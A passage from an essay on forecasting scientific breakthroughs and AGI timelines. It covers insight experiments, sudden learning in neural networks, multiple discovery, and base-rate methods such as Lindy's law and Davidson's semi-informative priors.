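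Before starting, the students also ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared these rankings with another one, based on how many of the students solved each problem. Their correlations translate into the following chances that a ranking put a problem the student solved above one the student failed:

| Basis of the ranking | Algebra | Insight problems |
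|---|---|---|
| The student's own feeling | 70% | 54% |
| How many students solved each problem | 80% | 89% |

On insight problems, the students' feelings were little better than a coin toss, while a simple count of other people's results worked very well. (Each student's own result made up about 2% of the count, which makes it look slightly more accurate than it was.) The students were also overconfident: they expected to solve 59% of the insight problems and solved 34%.

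This is about as close as anyone has come to an experimental test of Yudkowsky's claim that being near a solution feels the same as being far from it, and it mostly supports him. But the problems took only minutes, and somebody already knew the answers. Scientists usually work on problems nobody has solved, so they can't look up how many other people have succeeded.

The evidence that insights come without warning is also partly circular. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no clear criterion for calling something an insight problem, and proposed using flat ratings as the definition. If psychologists accept that, insights come without warning by definition. A researcher in the middle of a problem would still not know whether it was an insight problem.

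An earlier experiment by Metcalfe gives another reason to distrust the feeling of getting closer. Before 78% of the correct answers, people's ratings of how close they felt to a solution rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. The ratings tended to rise more steadily before wrong answers, so some people who felt they were getting closer were apparently convincing themselves of a wrong answer.

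### Later experiments on the same question

In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (2018), Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues gave 36 adults sets of three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them (here "horse"). About every five seconds, participants rated how close they felt to the answer from 0 to 4. Afterwards they said whether they had had an "Aha!" experience. Over the last three ratings, closeness rose by an average of 2.59 points with an "Aha!" experience and 1.43 points without one.

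This fits the 1987 result, though not perfectly. Ratings also rose somewhat before the final surge, and for problems that took four ratings to solve, the two curves overlapped completely. Metcalfe later worked with Hedne and Norman on *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving of Magic Tricks* (2016), in which people watched magic tricks and tried to work out how they were done. Their ratings rose about equally whether or not they reported an insight. Kizilirmak and colleagues point out that only 29% of the solutions in that study came with an "Aha!", against 76% in theirs, so a real difference might have been hard to detect.

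A bigger problem for these studies is that an "Aha!" may not mark a sudden change in thinking. In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) gave 377 students four puzzles that usually mislead people at first. The feeling was strongest in students whose first move was already correct. If it came from seeing a problem in a new way, it should have been strongest in those who started wrongly and recovered. Perhaps people say "Aha!" partly because they are pleased to have an answer. If so, a sudden feeling is weak evidence that the thinking behind it was sudden.

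### Progress that people don't notice

Someone can also make progress without feeling it. In 1990 the psychologist Kenneth Bowers and his colleagues showed people two sets of three words. The words in one set had a common associate (for "playing", "credit" and "report" it is "card"), and those in the other had none. People who could not find the associate still picked the right set roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A Macmillan textbook figure on this experiment is titled *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*, which goes too far, because the result shows that people had some knowledge they couldn't put into words, but not that it built up in steady steps.

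Durso, Rea and Dayton (1994), in *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight*, came closer to observing an insight as it built up. They used a riddle in which a man asks a bartender for a glass of water, the bartender points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The answer is that he had hiccups and the fright cured them. Participants rated how related the words were in every possible pair from a list of 14. People who had solved the riddle connected "surprise" with "remedy" and "relieved" with "thank you", while people who had failed did not.

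In a second experiment, other people made such ratings repeatedly while they were still working on the problem. The connections that mattered to the solution began to strengthen long before people found it. But fourteen words make 91 pairs, and Durso and colleagues knew which pairs to watch because they knew the answer. Someone who didn't know about the hiccups would have had no reason to watch "surprise" and "remedy". Pat, Danek and Kenett (2026), who are running a similar experiment with magic tricks, describe the timing of these changes as unclear.

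A sign that people could recognize without knowing the answer would be much more useful. In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (2025), Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues looked for one in videos of six mathematicians working alone at blackboards. The problems came from the Putnam competition, a university contest in which the median score is usually zero or one out of 120. One researcher recorded each time a mathematician's attention moved from one piece of writing to another. Another noted each time a mathematician said something like "Oh, I see!", which happened 24 times in about four hours.

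The researchers then calculated how predictable each move was from the mathematician's own behaviour over the previous minute. If someone looking at a diagram has nearly always turned next to the same equation, turning instead to a forgotten sketch across the room would be surprising. One mathematician made a surprising move, with a probability of only 11%, about thirty seconds before an insight.

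Behaviour began to grow less predictable more than two minutes before an insight. The average change was small, with the probability of a typical move falling from about 48% at ordinary times to 43% shortly before an insight. To check the result, Tabatabaeian and colleagues shuffled the order of the moves 500 times, and about 3% of the shuffles produced a rise in unpredictability as large as the real one.

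The researchers could calculate this without understanding the proofs, so in principle somebody could do it while a mathematician is working. But they started from known insights and looked back, which doesn't tell us how often a mathematician becomes unpredictable and then has no insight. The cause is also unclear, according to Scientific American. An idea may already have been forming, or the mathematicians may have become frustrated and started looking around the board for something new. If frustration is the cause, the same sign should appear in plenty of sessions that produce no insight.

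### Neural networks that learn suddenly

Researchers can see what is changing in a neural network more fully than in a mathematician, because they can inspect every number inside the network. Some networks show a very sharp version of the pattern, performing at chance for most of their training and then suddenly getting nearly everything right.

In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues studied a problem in which partial knowledge appears worthless. A network receives a string of, for example, 50 ones and zeros, and must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. Using only two of them doesn't help, because the third can always flip the answer, so accuracy stays at 50% until the network uses all three. One possible explanation for how the network finds them is a random search through the 19,600 possible sets of three positions.

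Barak and colleagues worked out mathematically that each training step should push the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for the right positions slightly further than the others, and they found this drift in real networks while accuracy was still flat. They also repeated training from many random starting points and measured how long each run took. If the networks had been searching by luck, like the player rolling a twenty-sided die in the first section, a few would have succeeded almost at once, but none did.

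Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed another case in 2023. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, as a clock gives the remainder after dividing by 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the network had memorised these but still failed on the other sums. It got those right only around 10,000 passes later.

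The researchers studied the finished network and found that it had learned to add by turning numbers into angles and rotating around a circle, using only five rotation speeds. They then went back to saved copies from earlier in training and tested how well each one did with everything but those five speeds removed. This score improved steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while the ordinary test score barely moved. The ordinary score jumped afterwards, when training removed the memorised answers that had been masking the general method.

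So the network made gradual progress for thousands of passes, and someone with the right measurement could have followed it. But Nanda and colleagues could define that measurement only after working out how the finished network solved the problem. The same difficulty arose with Durso's word pairs, and it explains why Fermi could calculate his k factor only after others had discovered fission. Even with the measurement, Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

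Later research helps explain why the jump is sudden, but not how to predict when it will come. In 2025 Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed that, in some networks of this kind, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic stop learning before the general method can appear. When they changed a formula to avoid the errors, the jump happened without the extra pressure towards small weights that such training normally needs. A researcher watching one of the stalled networks would have had no reason to suspect that rounding errors were holding it back.

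Rosie Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that chance can also make progress look sudden. They trained many language models at each size, varying only the random starting conditions. On some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that learned the skill and a group that didn't. The share that learned it rose smoothly as the models got bigger. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen several failures followed by a sudden jump.

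This is encouraging for forecasts that give probabilities, because the chance of success may follow a smooth curve even if no single attempt does. But Zhao and colleagues could find the curve only by repeating the experiment many times with different random numbers, and nobody can rerun the history of physics that way.

Conversely, Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues found in 2025 that a smooth overall curve can be the sum of many small jumps, each on a different group of examples. A particular skill may therefore arrive suddenly even when the average improves steadily.

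### Discoveries that several people make at once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention. They thought a discovery becomes close to inevitable once a culture has all the materials for it.

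The date of a breakthrough may depend less on individual genius than people imagine. If so, the world would still have had a telephone within a few years without Bell, and there is one less reason to think such dates are pure accident.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been credited to two if the second person had not heard the news and stopped. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, most of them made by two people.

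The historian of science Derek de Solla Price soon offered a less grand explanation. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Many apples will have two or three hands on them, although nothing about those apples made them especially ripe. The number of hands per apple follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution with an average of one:

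| People who reached the same apple or discovery | Apples expected out of 1,000 | Merton's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed a chance model of discovery, in which many people attempt the same discovery, each with a small chance of success, and sometimes more than one succeeds. The model closely matches the number of discoveries made independently by two, three or four people. But there are about four times as many discoveries made by five or more people as it predicts, which suggests that some discoveries were easier to make than others. Historians may also notice a discovery with five claimants more readily than one with two.

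In the apple model, 368 apples have one hand on them and another 368 have none. A field could therefore have many breakthroughs for which "the time is ripe" but which nobody makes for years. In many of Merton's own cases, the discoverers were ten or more years apart.

People who compile these lists also have to decide what counts as the same discovery. Critics have complained that Ogburn and Thomas sometimes grouped quite different machines under a general name. The lists are also made in hindsight, and in 1870 nobody could have counted the people who were about to invent the telephone. Today an observer can see several laboratories racing for the same goal, which shows that the people in them think it is within reach. They can be wrong, as they were in 1989, when many laboratories raced to reproduce cold fusion and the effect turned out not to exist.

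### Anomalies that warn without giving a date

Researchers sometimes have clear evidence that an important idea is missing. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that Mercury was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. He calculated that the point where the planet's orbit comes closest to the sun was shifting 38 arcseconds a century too fast. Later astronomers corrected this to 43, just over a hundredth of a degree.

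Le Verrier had explained a similar discrepancy before. Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said an unseen planet must be pulling on it. He therefore proposed another planet, inside Mercury's orbit. It became known as Vulcan, and several people thought they had seen it. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing Newton's law instead, so that gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 rather than 2. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds.

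For 56 years, astronomers knew that something was wrong and could say by how much. A forecaster in 1900 could have used that number to test any new theory, but not to estimate when the explanation would come. The discrepancy stayed the same size from 1859 to 1914, even as physicists got closer to relativity.

Nor could anyone tell from the size of the discrepancy what kind of explanation it needed. Similar anomalies have ended very differently:

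| Anomaly | Noticed | Explained | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus strays from its predicted path | 1821 | 1846 | An unseen planet |
| Mercury's orbit shifts too fast | 1859 | 1915 | A new theory of gravity |
| Galaxies in clusters move too fast | 1933 | Not yet | Most astronomers expect an unknown kind of matter |
| The Pioneer space probes slow down too much | 1998 | 2012 | Heat from the probes themselves |
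| Neutrinos seem to travel faster than light | 2011 | 2012 | A badly connected cable |

These are famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of anomalies lead to a breakthrough. They do show that the wait can range from a few months to more than ninety years. A crisis in Kuhn's sense, in which a field loses confidence in its paradigm, might be a better warning than any single anomaly. But physicists were not in a crisis over Mercury, and Einstein started from other problems.

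### Predicting which ideas will come together

Many discoveries combine existing ideas, so researchers have tried to predict new combinations from publication data. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.954 and 0.967 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores don't mean that the method can predict about 96% of breakthroughs.

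They predict only whether research will link two concepts. They start from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that tags each paper with the concepts it covers. For each year, they draw a network that links two concepts if enough papers mention both. In quantum computing, the threshold was two papers in the early years and seven by 2023. A machine-learning model then uses the shape of the network to estimate whether a given pair will be linked one to five years later. One of the most useful clues is how many other concepts are linked to both, with extra weight for those that have few other links. People often use similar reasoning when they guess that two strangers with several close friends in common will eventually meet.

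The figure of about 0.96 is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that had a link in the later year than to one that didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Maillart and colleagues got similar results for quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and brain implants, and their five-year forecasts were about as good as their one-year ones.

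Some of this success is less impressive than it sounds, because the most useful clue for the longer forecasts was whether the link already existed. The model was partly predicting that ideas people combine today will still be combined in five years. Its forecasts of how many papers would mention both concepts were less accurate, with typical errors of 57% after one year and 82% after five.

Maillart and colleagues distinguish the first meaningful combination of two separate ideas from a discovery that later proves to have a large impact. They forecast only the appearance and strengthening of links between ideas, which they call structural precursors. They leave it to later work to test whether those links lead to important discoveries more often than others do, so for now "forecasting breakthroughs" overstates what they have shown.

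The method gives a probability for the link in each of the next five years, but not a date for a breakthrough. It can also only link concepts that are already in the catalogue, so MacIntyre's argument about the wheel still applies to ideas that have no name yet. In 1937 a similar model might have linked "neutron" with "uranium", which physicists were already combining, but it could not have linked either to "nuclear fission", because no paper had used the term.

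The tags are another possible source of error. In one example, the model predicts stronger ties between quantum technologies and "generative grammar", a theory in linguistics. Maillart and colleagues read this as a sign that quantum computing and AI are converging. It seems at least as likely that the tagging software mislabeled work on generative AI as generative grammar.

Other researchers try to recognise breakthroughs by their effects. In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) score US patents on impact, novelty and disruption, meaning how far they make earlier work obsolete. They combine the three scores using the same family of averages that Fourati applied to AGI. When they tuned the formula to match inventions from the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the best version depended on the weakest of the three scores. They report that the patent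 on the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that much of modern biology relies on, scores very well on impact and disruption but less well on novelty. A formula that depends on the weakest score would therefore give this patent a lower overall score.

The main limitation for a forecaster is that the method measures impact by counting citations from later patents. Those citations don't exist until other inventors have built on the discovery, so the method finds breakthroughs that have already happened.

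Ian Hutchins, George Santangelo and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, tried to shorten that delay. In 2019 they used the first two years of citations to a paper to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite it. They were right 84% of the time, but most papers never get such a citation, so predicting "no" for every paper would also be right most of the time. On a stricter measure, which ignores correct predictions of "no", they scored 0.56 out of 1. A model would get that score if 44% of the papers it picked were false alarms and it missed 44% of the papers it should have picked. The method can help a funder notice useful work early, but only after the discovery has been published.

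### Why rare events produce false alarms

Suppose somebody builds a model that ranks pairs of ideas by their chance of leading to a breakthrough, with an AUC of 0.96. Suppose the field has 100,000 untried pairs, of which 100 will lead to a breakthrough in the next five years. The AUC compares one success with one failure, as if both were equally common, but this field has 999 failures for every success. We therefore can't tell from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

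The user has to choose how high a score should count as an alarm. If the scores of successes and failures form two bell curves of the same width, the results look like this:

| Share of failures that set off an alarm | Breakthroughs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 100 | 21% |

No setting both catches most of the breakthroughs and keeps the number of alarms small. The loosest catches most of them, but the user has to look through more than 5,000 alarms. About one alarm in five is correct at the strictest setting, which misses nearly three-quarters of the breakthroughs.

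The model could still be valuable. Even the loosest setting raises the chance that a pair is worth pursuing from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 63. Those odds might suit a funder who can give many small grants, since one success could make up for dozens of failures, but someone who announced a breakthrough every time the model flagged a pair would be wrong about 62 times out of 63.

Warnings about dates work the same way. Suppose a field has a breakthrough once every 50 years on average, and a sign appears in the year before 80% of its breakthroughs but also in 5% of other years. In 500 years, the sign would appear before eight breakthroughs and raise about 25 false alarms. Seeing it would therefore raise the estimated chance of a breakthrough in the next year from 2% to about 25%. That would be an excellent forecast by the standards of this subject, but it requires knowing how often the sign appears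 when no breakthrough follows, and the studies of sudden insights and combined ideas have not yet measured that for breakthroughs.

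## Estimating a date from how often breakthroughs happen

A forecaster with no percentage to go on and no reliable warning sign can still ask how often breakthroughs happen. The simplest case is the twenty-sided die from the first section, where each roll has a 5% chance of coming up 1 and ending the game, no matter how many rolls have already failed. The die has a constant hazard rate, which is the statistical term for the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet.

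A constant hazard rate gives a probability for every future date. The chance of missing on one roll is 0.95, so the chance of missing n times in a row is 0.95ⁿ, and the chance of finishing within n rolls is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The chance of finishing is 23% within five rolls, 51% within 14, 64% within 20 and 90% within 45. The average wait is 20 rolls, but just over half of players finish within 14, because a few very long games pull the average up.

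Forecasts like this are well calibrated, even though they tend to look foolish afterwards. If a thousand players say before each roll that they have a 64% chance of finishing within 20 rolls, about 64% of those statements will come true. But the expected wait is still 20 rolls just before a player rolls the 1, so anyone who collects only the last forecast from each game will find that every one was 19 rolls too long.

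The same thing can happen to experts. Suppose they know that a breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening each year. Every year they correctly say that the expected wait is fifty years. About one in 25 of these statements will come two years or less before the breakthrough, and people will remember that one. Wilbur Wright's prediction of fifty years could have been one of these, though nothing suggests that he was thinking about averages.

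### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics is a good place to check whether research ever behaves like the die, because we usually know when somebody posed a famous conjecture and often when somebody settled it. AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, so averaging only the solved ones would have made the typical wait look too short. The researchers used a method common in medical statistics, which takes into account how long each open conjecture has gone unsolved without guessing when it will be solved.

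In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that the share of conjectures still unsolved falls with age roughly as it would if the chance of a solution were the same every year. The best fit has a half-life of 117 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 170 per year, or 6% per decade. At this rate, about one conjecture in eight would stay unsolved for more than 350 years, as Fermat's last theorem did.

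This is a little surprising. The easy conjectures should be solved first, leaving the hard ones, so the rate should drop as conjectures get older. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians has made up for the greater difficulty.

Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the typical wait look shorter than it is. Hard problems may also become famous because they are hard, which would make the wait look longer. And few conjectures are old enough to show what happens after several centuries. The half-life could therefore be too short or too long, but it is one of the few rates in this subject based on a list of cases rather than one or two stories.

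### Alexander's rule for an unknown rate

Nobody has a long list of past AI paradigms from which to estimate when the next will come. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* instead uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a situation will last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so Alexander expects about nine more before an advance of the same size.

The rule assumes that we are looking at the current paradigm at a random moment in its life, so we are as likely to be in its first quarter as in its last. Suppose the paradigm has lasted T years. If it ends within t more years, its whole life is at most T + t years, so at least T/(T + t) of it is already over. The chance that we are that far along is 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

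With T = 9, the chance of a new paradigm within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Within nine years it is 9/18, or 50%. The table applies the formula to five landmarks from Alexander's list.

| Last advance of the same size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years |
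| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Alexander bases his 25% chance within three to five years on the transformer and deep learning. Someone who thinks AGI needs a change as deep as the one in 1967 would have to allow about 20 years for the same chance. Even for an advance the size of the transformer, the rule leaves a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years (last column).

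The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall. He visited it in 1969, when it was eight years old, and calculated a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later. Gott published the story in 1993, so it deserves the same caution as other forecasts reported after the outcome.

Under Alexander's rule, the hazard rate falls over time instead of staying constant as it does with the die. The chance of a breakthrough in the next year is 1 in 10 after nine years of waiting and 1 in 60 after 59. This makes sense when nobody knows how many sides the die has, because a player who has rolled 59 times without a 1 should start to suspect that it has a lot.

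### Objections to the rule

Davidson (2021) calls this kind of reasoning suspect in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He imagines somebody guessing that a building will stand for another month because it has already stood for one. We know that most buildings last far longer, but the rule doesn't use that knowledge. He accepts that the rule is roughly right for something that has already lasted much longer than anyone expected.

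It's hard to call the wait since the transformer surprising. The gaps between landmarks on Alexander's list range from two years to more than forty, so a wait of at least nine years for the next big change would have astonished few people in 2017.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people don't ask about AI at random. One reader made this point in a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work. If the number of people who care about the date keeps doubling until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will ask within one doubling period of its arrival. Anyone asking today should therefore expect AGI sooner than the rule implies. But interest can also collapse before a breakthrough comes. It grew quickly in the early 1980s, when companies were buying "expert systems" built from hand-written rules, and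 then collapsed, so this argument would have misled someone who used it in 1984.

Alexander considers a different objection, that the next idea will be harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones. He replies that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out. He expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast, and he calls the rule "a useful upper bound". That seems too strong, because the number of researchers could stop growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

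### Davidson's method

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a field of research, and has learned little each year since except that AGI has not arrived. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at the same cost or less. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is to arrive in the years ahead.

The calculation starts with the chance that research would succeed in its first year, which Davidson prefers to set at 1 in 300. Each failed year is weak evidence that the problem is hard, so it lowers the estimate slightly. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n).

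Assuming that no system yet meets Davidson's definition, there had been 70 failed years by 2026. The chance of AGI in the next year is therefore 1/370, and the chance of failure is 369/370. If that year fails, the chance that the following year also fails is 370/371, and so on up to 378/379 for the tenth year. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 369/379, because each denominator except the last cancels with the next numerator. The chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 369/379 = 10/379, or about 2.6%.

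In 2021 Davidson used the same inputs and got a probability of 16/379, about 4%, for AGI by the end of 2036. Six more years without AGI have reduced the numerator from 16 to 10 and left the denominator unchanged.

Seventy years of failure make surprisingly little difference here, since they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Somebody who expected AGI to take centuries has learned little from a few decades without it. The low forecast comes almost entirely from the starting value, so that is the number to argue about. Davidson drew on several kinds of past case to choose it:

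- He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields set themselves and reached, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he marked it down, and got anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in 300.
- Perhaps two past developments changed work and society as much as AGI might. This suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
- The mathematical conjectures suggest about 1 in 170, which is the 117-year half-life turned into a yearly rate. He considers this the least relevant of his comparisons.

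He thinks all these arguments are fairly weak and accepts values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%.

Refusing to choose a starting value doesn't help. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for people who know nothing about an event's chances starts at 50%. Applied to AI, it implies that in 1956 there was a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. It also gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, which Davidson considers far too high because the 50% starting value was too high.

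A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a post that explains the method, rejected the idea of a "first trial", arguing that there was no clear first attempt at AGI and no sensible way to give one a probability that also bears on all later attempts. Davidson can partly answer this, because a first-year chance of 1 in 300 is equivalent to a 25% chance within the first hundred years, and people can judge that figure without imagining a single attempt in 1956. But he concedes that it is unrealistic to treat every year as having the same underlying chance.

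Davidson's formula also shows how much the building objection matters for Alexander's forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had given even odds of another advance as big as the transformer within nine years. Davidson's formula converts those odds to a first-year chance of 1 in 10. After nine years without such an advance, the chance of one in the next three years is 3/21, or 14%, instead of Alexander's 25%, and the median remaining wait is 18 years instead of nine.

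### Counting researchers or computing power

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so counting years may miss most of the change in effort. Davidson therefore tried two other units, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single system. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI needs. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000.

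| What counts as one attempt | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The researcher figure is higher because Davidson thought AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. The computing figure is higher still because he expected computing to become much cheaper and developers to spend much more on it. Part of the increase comes from starting the count later, since early computers were so weak that we learn little from their failures.

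These figures need a substantial update. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Many of the attempts that Davidson expected by 2036 have therefore already happened and, by his definition, failed. The number remaining depends on how much further developers can raise their spending.

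Davidson's overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. It combines the three ways of counting and allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. He also calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance that a new paradigm will arrive within ten years, meaning one new idea as important as the transformer. AI has had ideas of that size before. The simplest version of Davidson's method gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the same period. These estimates are compatible because a new paradigm could arrive and still fall far short of AGI.

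Davidson's method also deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. That would be harder to argue in 2026, so a forecaster should treat his result as a starting point and adjust it for what AI can now do.

### If several breakthroughs are missing

Neither method requires the forecaster to decide how many ideas are missing. Suppose instead that AGI needs a definite number of them and that the field finds one every eight years on average. This rate is only an illustration, but it lies between the two we get from Alexander's list by counting all six landmarks over about seventy years or only the four since 2010.

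At that rate, we would expect 1.25 breakthroughs in ten years. The actual number varies by chance, as the number of hands on each apple does in Price's model of multiple discovery. The chance of no breakthroughs in ten years is 29%, of exactly one 36%, and of exactly two 22%. The chance of at least one is therefore 71%, of at least two 36%, and of at least three 13%.

This assumes that researchers find the missing ideas one after another. If each had its own team, and each team had the same rate of one per eight years, the chances would be much better:

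| Breakthroughs missing | All found within 10 years, one after another | Within 20 years, one after another | Within 10 years, all at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% | 71% |
| 2 | 36% | 71% | 51% |
| 3 | 13% | 46% | 36% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 4% | 13% |

The last row is for six problems, the number on Bouchard's list of unsolved problems. The chance of solving all six one after another in the seven years from 2025 to 2032 is about 0.03%, which would fit Bouchard's forecast of well under 0.1% for AGI. The chance would be 4% if six teams worked at the same time, and 58% if one idea solved all six problems. Bouchard did not calculate his figure this way, but defending it would require explaining why researchers couldn't work on the problems in parallel or solve several with one idea.

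Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows how many breakthroughs are missing, which makes a forecast less certain, but a forecast is still possible. Someone who thinks one, two and three missing breakthroughs are equally likely can average the probabilities for those cases (71%, 36% and 13%) to get 40%. Most of the disagreement will be about how likely each number is, and little in the record helps to settle that.

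Davidson's estimated chance of AGI by 2036 also rose, surprisingly, when he split AGI into parts. It went from 4.2% to 5.4% with two independent parts, and to 6.9% with 100. This happened because he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25%. A project with many parts almost never finishes early, so some of the probability moved from the first decades to later ones, including ours. He assumed only that at least one part was still missing, so someone confident that several are missing should get a lower figure.

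### What counts as one breakthrough

The rate depends heavily on which advances are counted. Six landmarks in seventy years is about one every twelve years, which gives a 57% chance of at least one more in the next ten years. Four since 2010 is one every four years, which raises that chance to 92%.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, separates ordinary engineering from "standard breakthroughs", such as the reasoning models of 2024, and from paradigm shifts, such as the transformer. The three don't happen equally often, so a forecaster who believes that AGI needs a paradigm shift can't use a rate that also counts standard breakthroughs.

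A list can also seem to show acceleration when progress is slowing. On Alexander's list, the gaps since 1967 are about 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. In a hypothetical field, breakthroughs might come after gaps of 12, 6, 4 and 3 years, with each half as important as the last. If the first is worth 12 points, the others are worth 6, 3 and 1.5. The field then gains one point a year during the first two gaps, 0.75 during the third and 0.5 during the fourth. If importance keeps halving, the field's total will never reach 24 points, however quickly the breakthroughs come.

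Something like this may have happened to the AI list, because people remember small advances from two years ago but forget those from fifty years ago. The list gives the reasoning models of 2024 the same weight as deep learning, but whether they matter as much is a matter of judgment. The fairest remedy is to decide, before counting, how big an advance has to be to qualify, and then to apply the same standard to 1975 as to 2025.

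### The delay between an idea and its full use

A new idea rarely changes much in the year it is published. If the missing idea comes once every eight years on average, the chance of having it within ten years is 71%. But if it then needs five years of development, the technology will be finished within ten years only if the idea comes in the first five, and the chance of that is 46%. If development takes seven years, the chance falls to 31%.

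Bouchard wrote that even if researchers found the right paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to AGI within seven years. The critic mentioned in the first section asked readers to imagine being told in 2018 that an AI method described in only a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and some 40,000 papers, and go from failing a school science test to solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. LLMs did this, though nearly everyone would have called the prediction absurd. The critic thought even odds for a delay of seven years or less would be a more reasonable starting point.

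Bouchard replied that a lot of progress in seven years isn't the same as reaching AGI. LLMs had already been in development for seven years, and most people who expected them to become AGI still thought it would take at least two more. Bouchard also pointed out that the main algorithm for training neural networks dates from about 1970, but deep learning took off only four decades later. Yann LeCun, who published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, said in 2024 that it would take at least another decade.

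Both examples depend on the starting point. The critic started in 2018, shortly before LLMs began to work well, and chose the most successful method in the history of AI. Bouchard started with one component that was of little use until computers became fast enough. A seven-year delay has clearly happened for one very large breakthrough, so "extremely unlikely" seems too confident, but one case can't show that such a delay is as likely as not.

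The next method could go from invention to product faster because companies already have much of the equipment and software. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and that companies with enormous data centres won't have to do this again. The critic made a similar point about software for running large experiments. Another commenter doubted that the next method would be faster, since companies have tuned much of this equipment and software for current methods. That would matter a great deal for a new idea that isn't a variation on deep learning, but little otherwise.

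The missing idea may also already exist in a paper that few people have read. In that case, the forecast depends only on how long it takes people to notice the idea and develop it.

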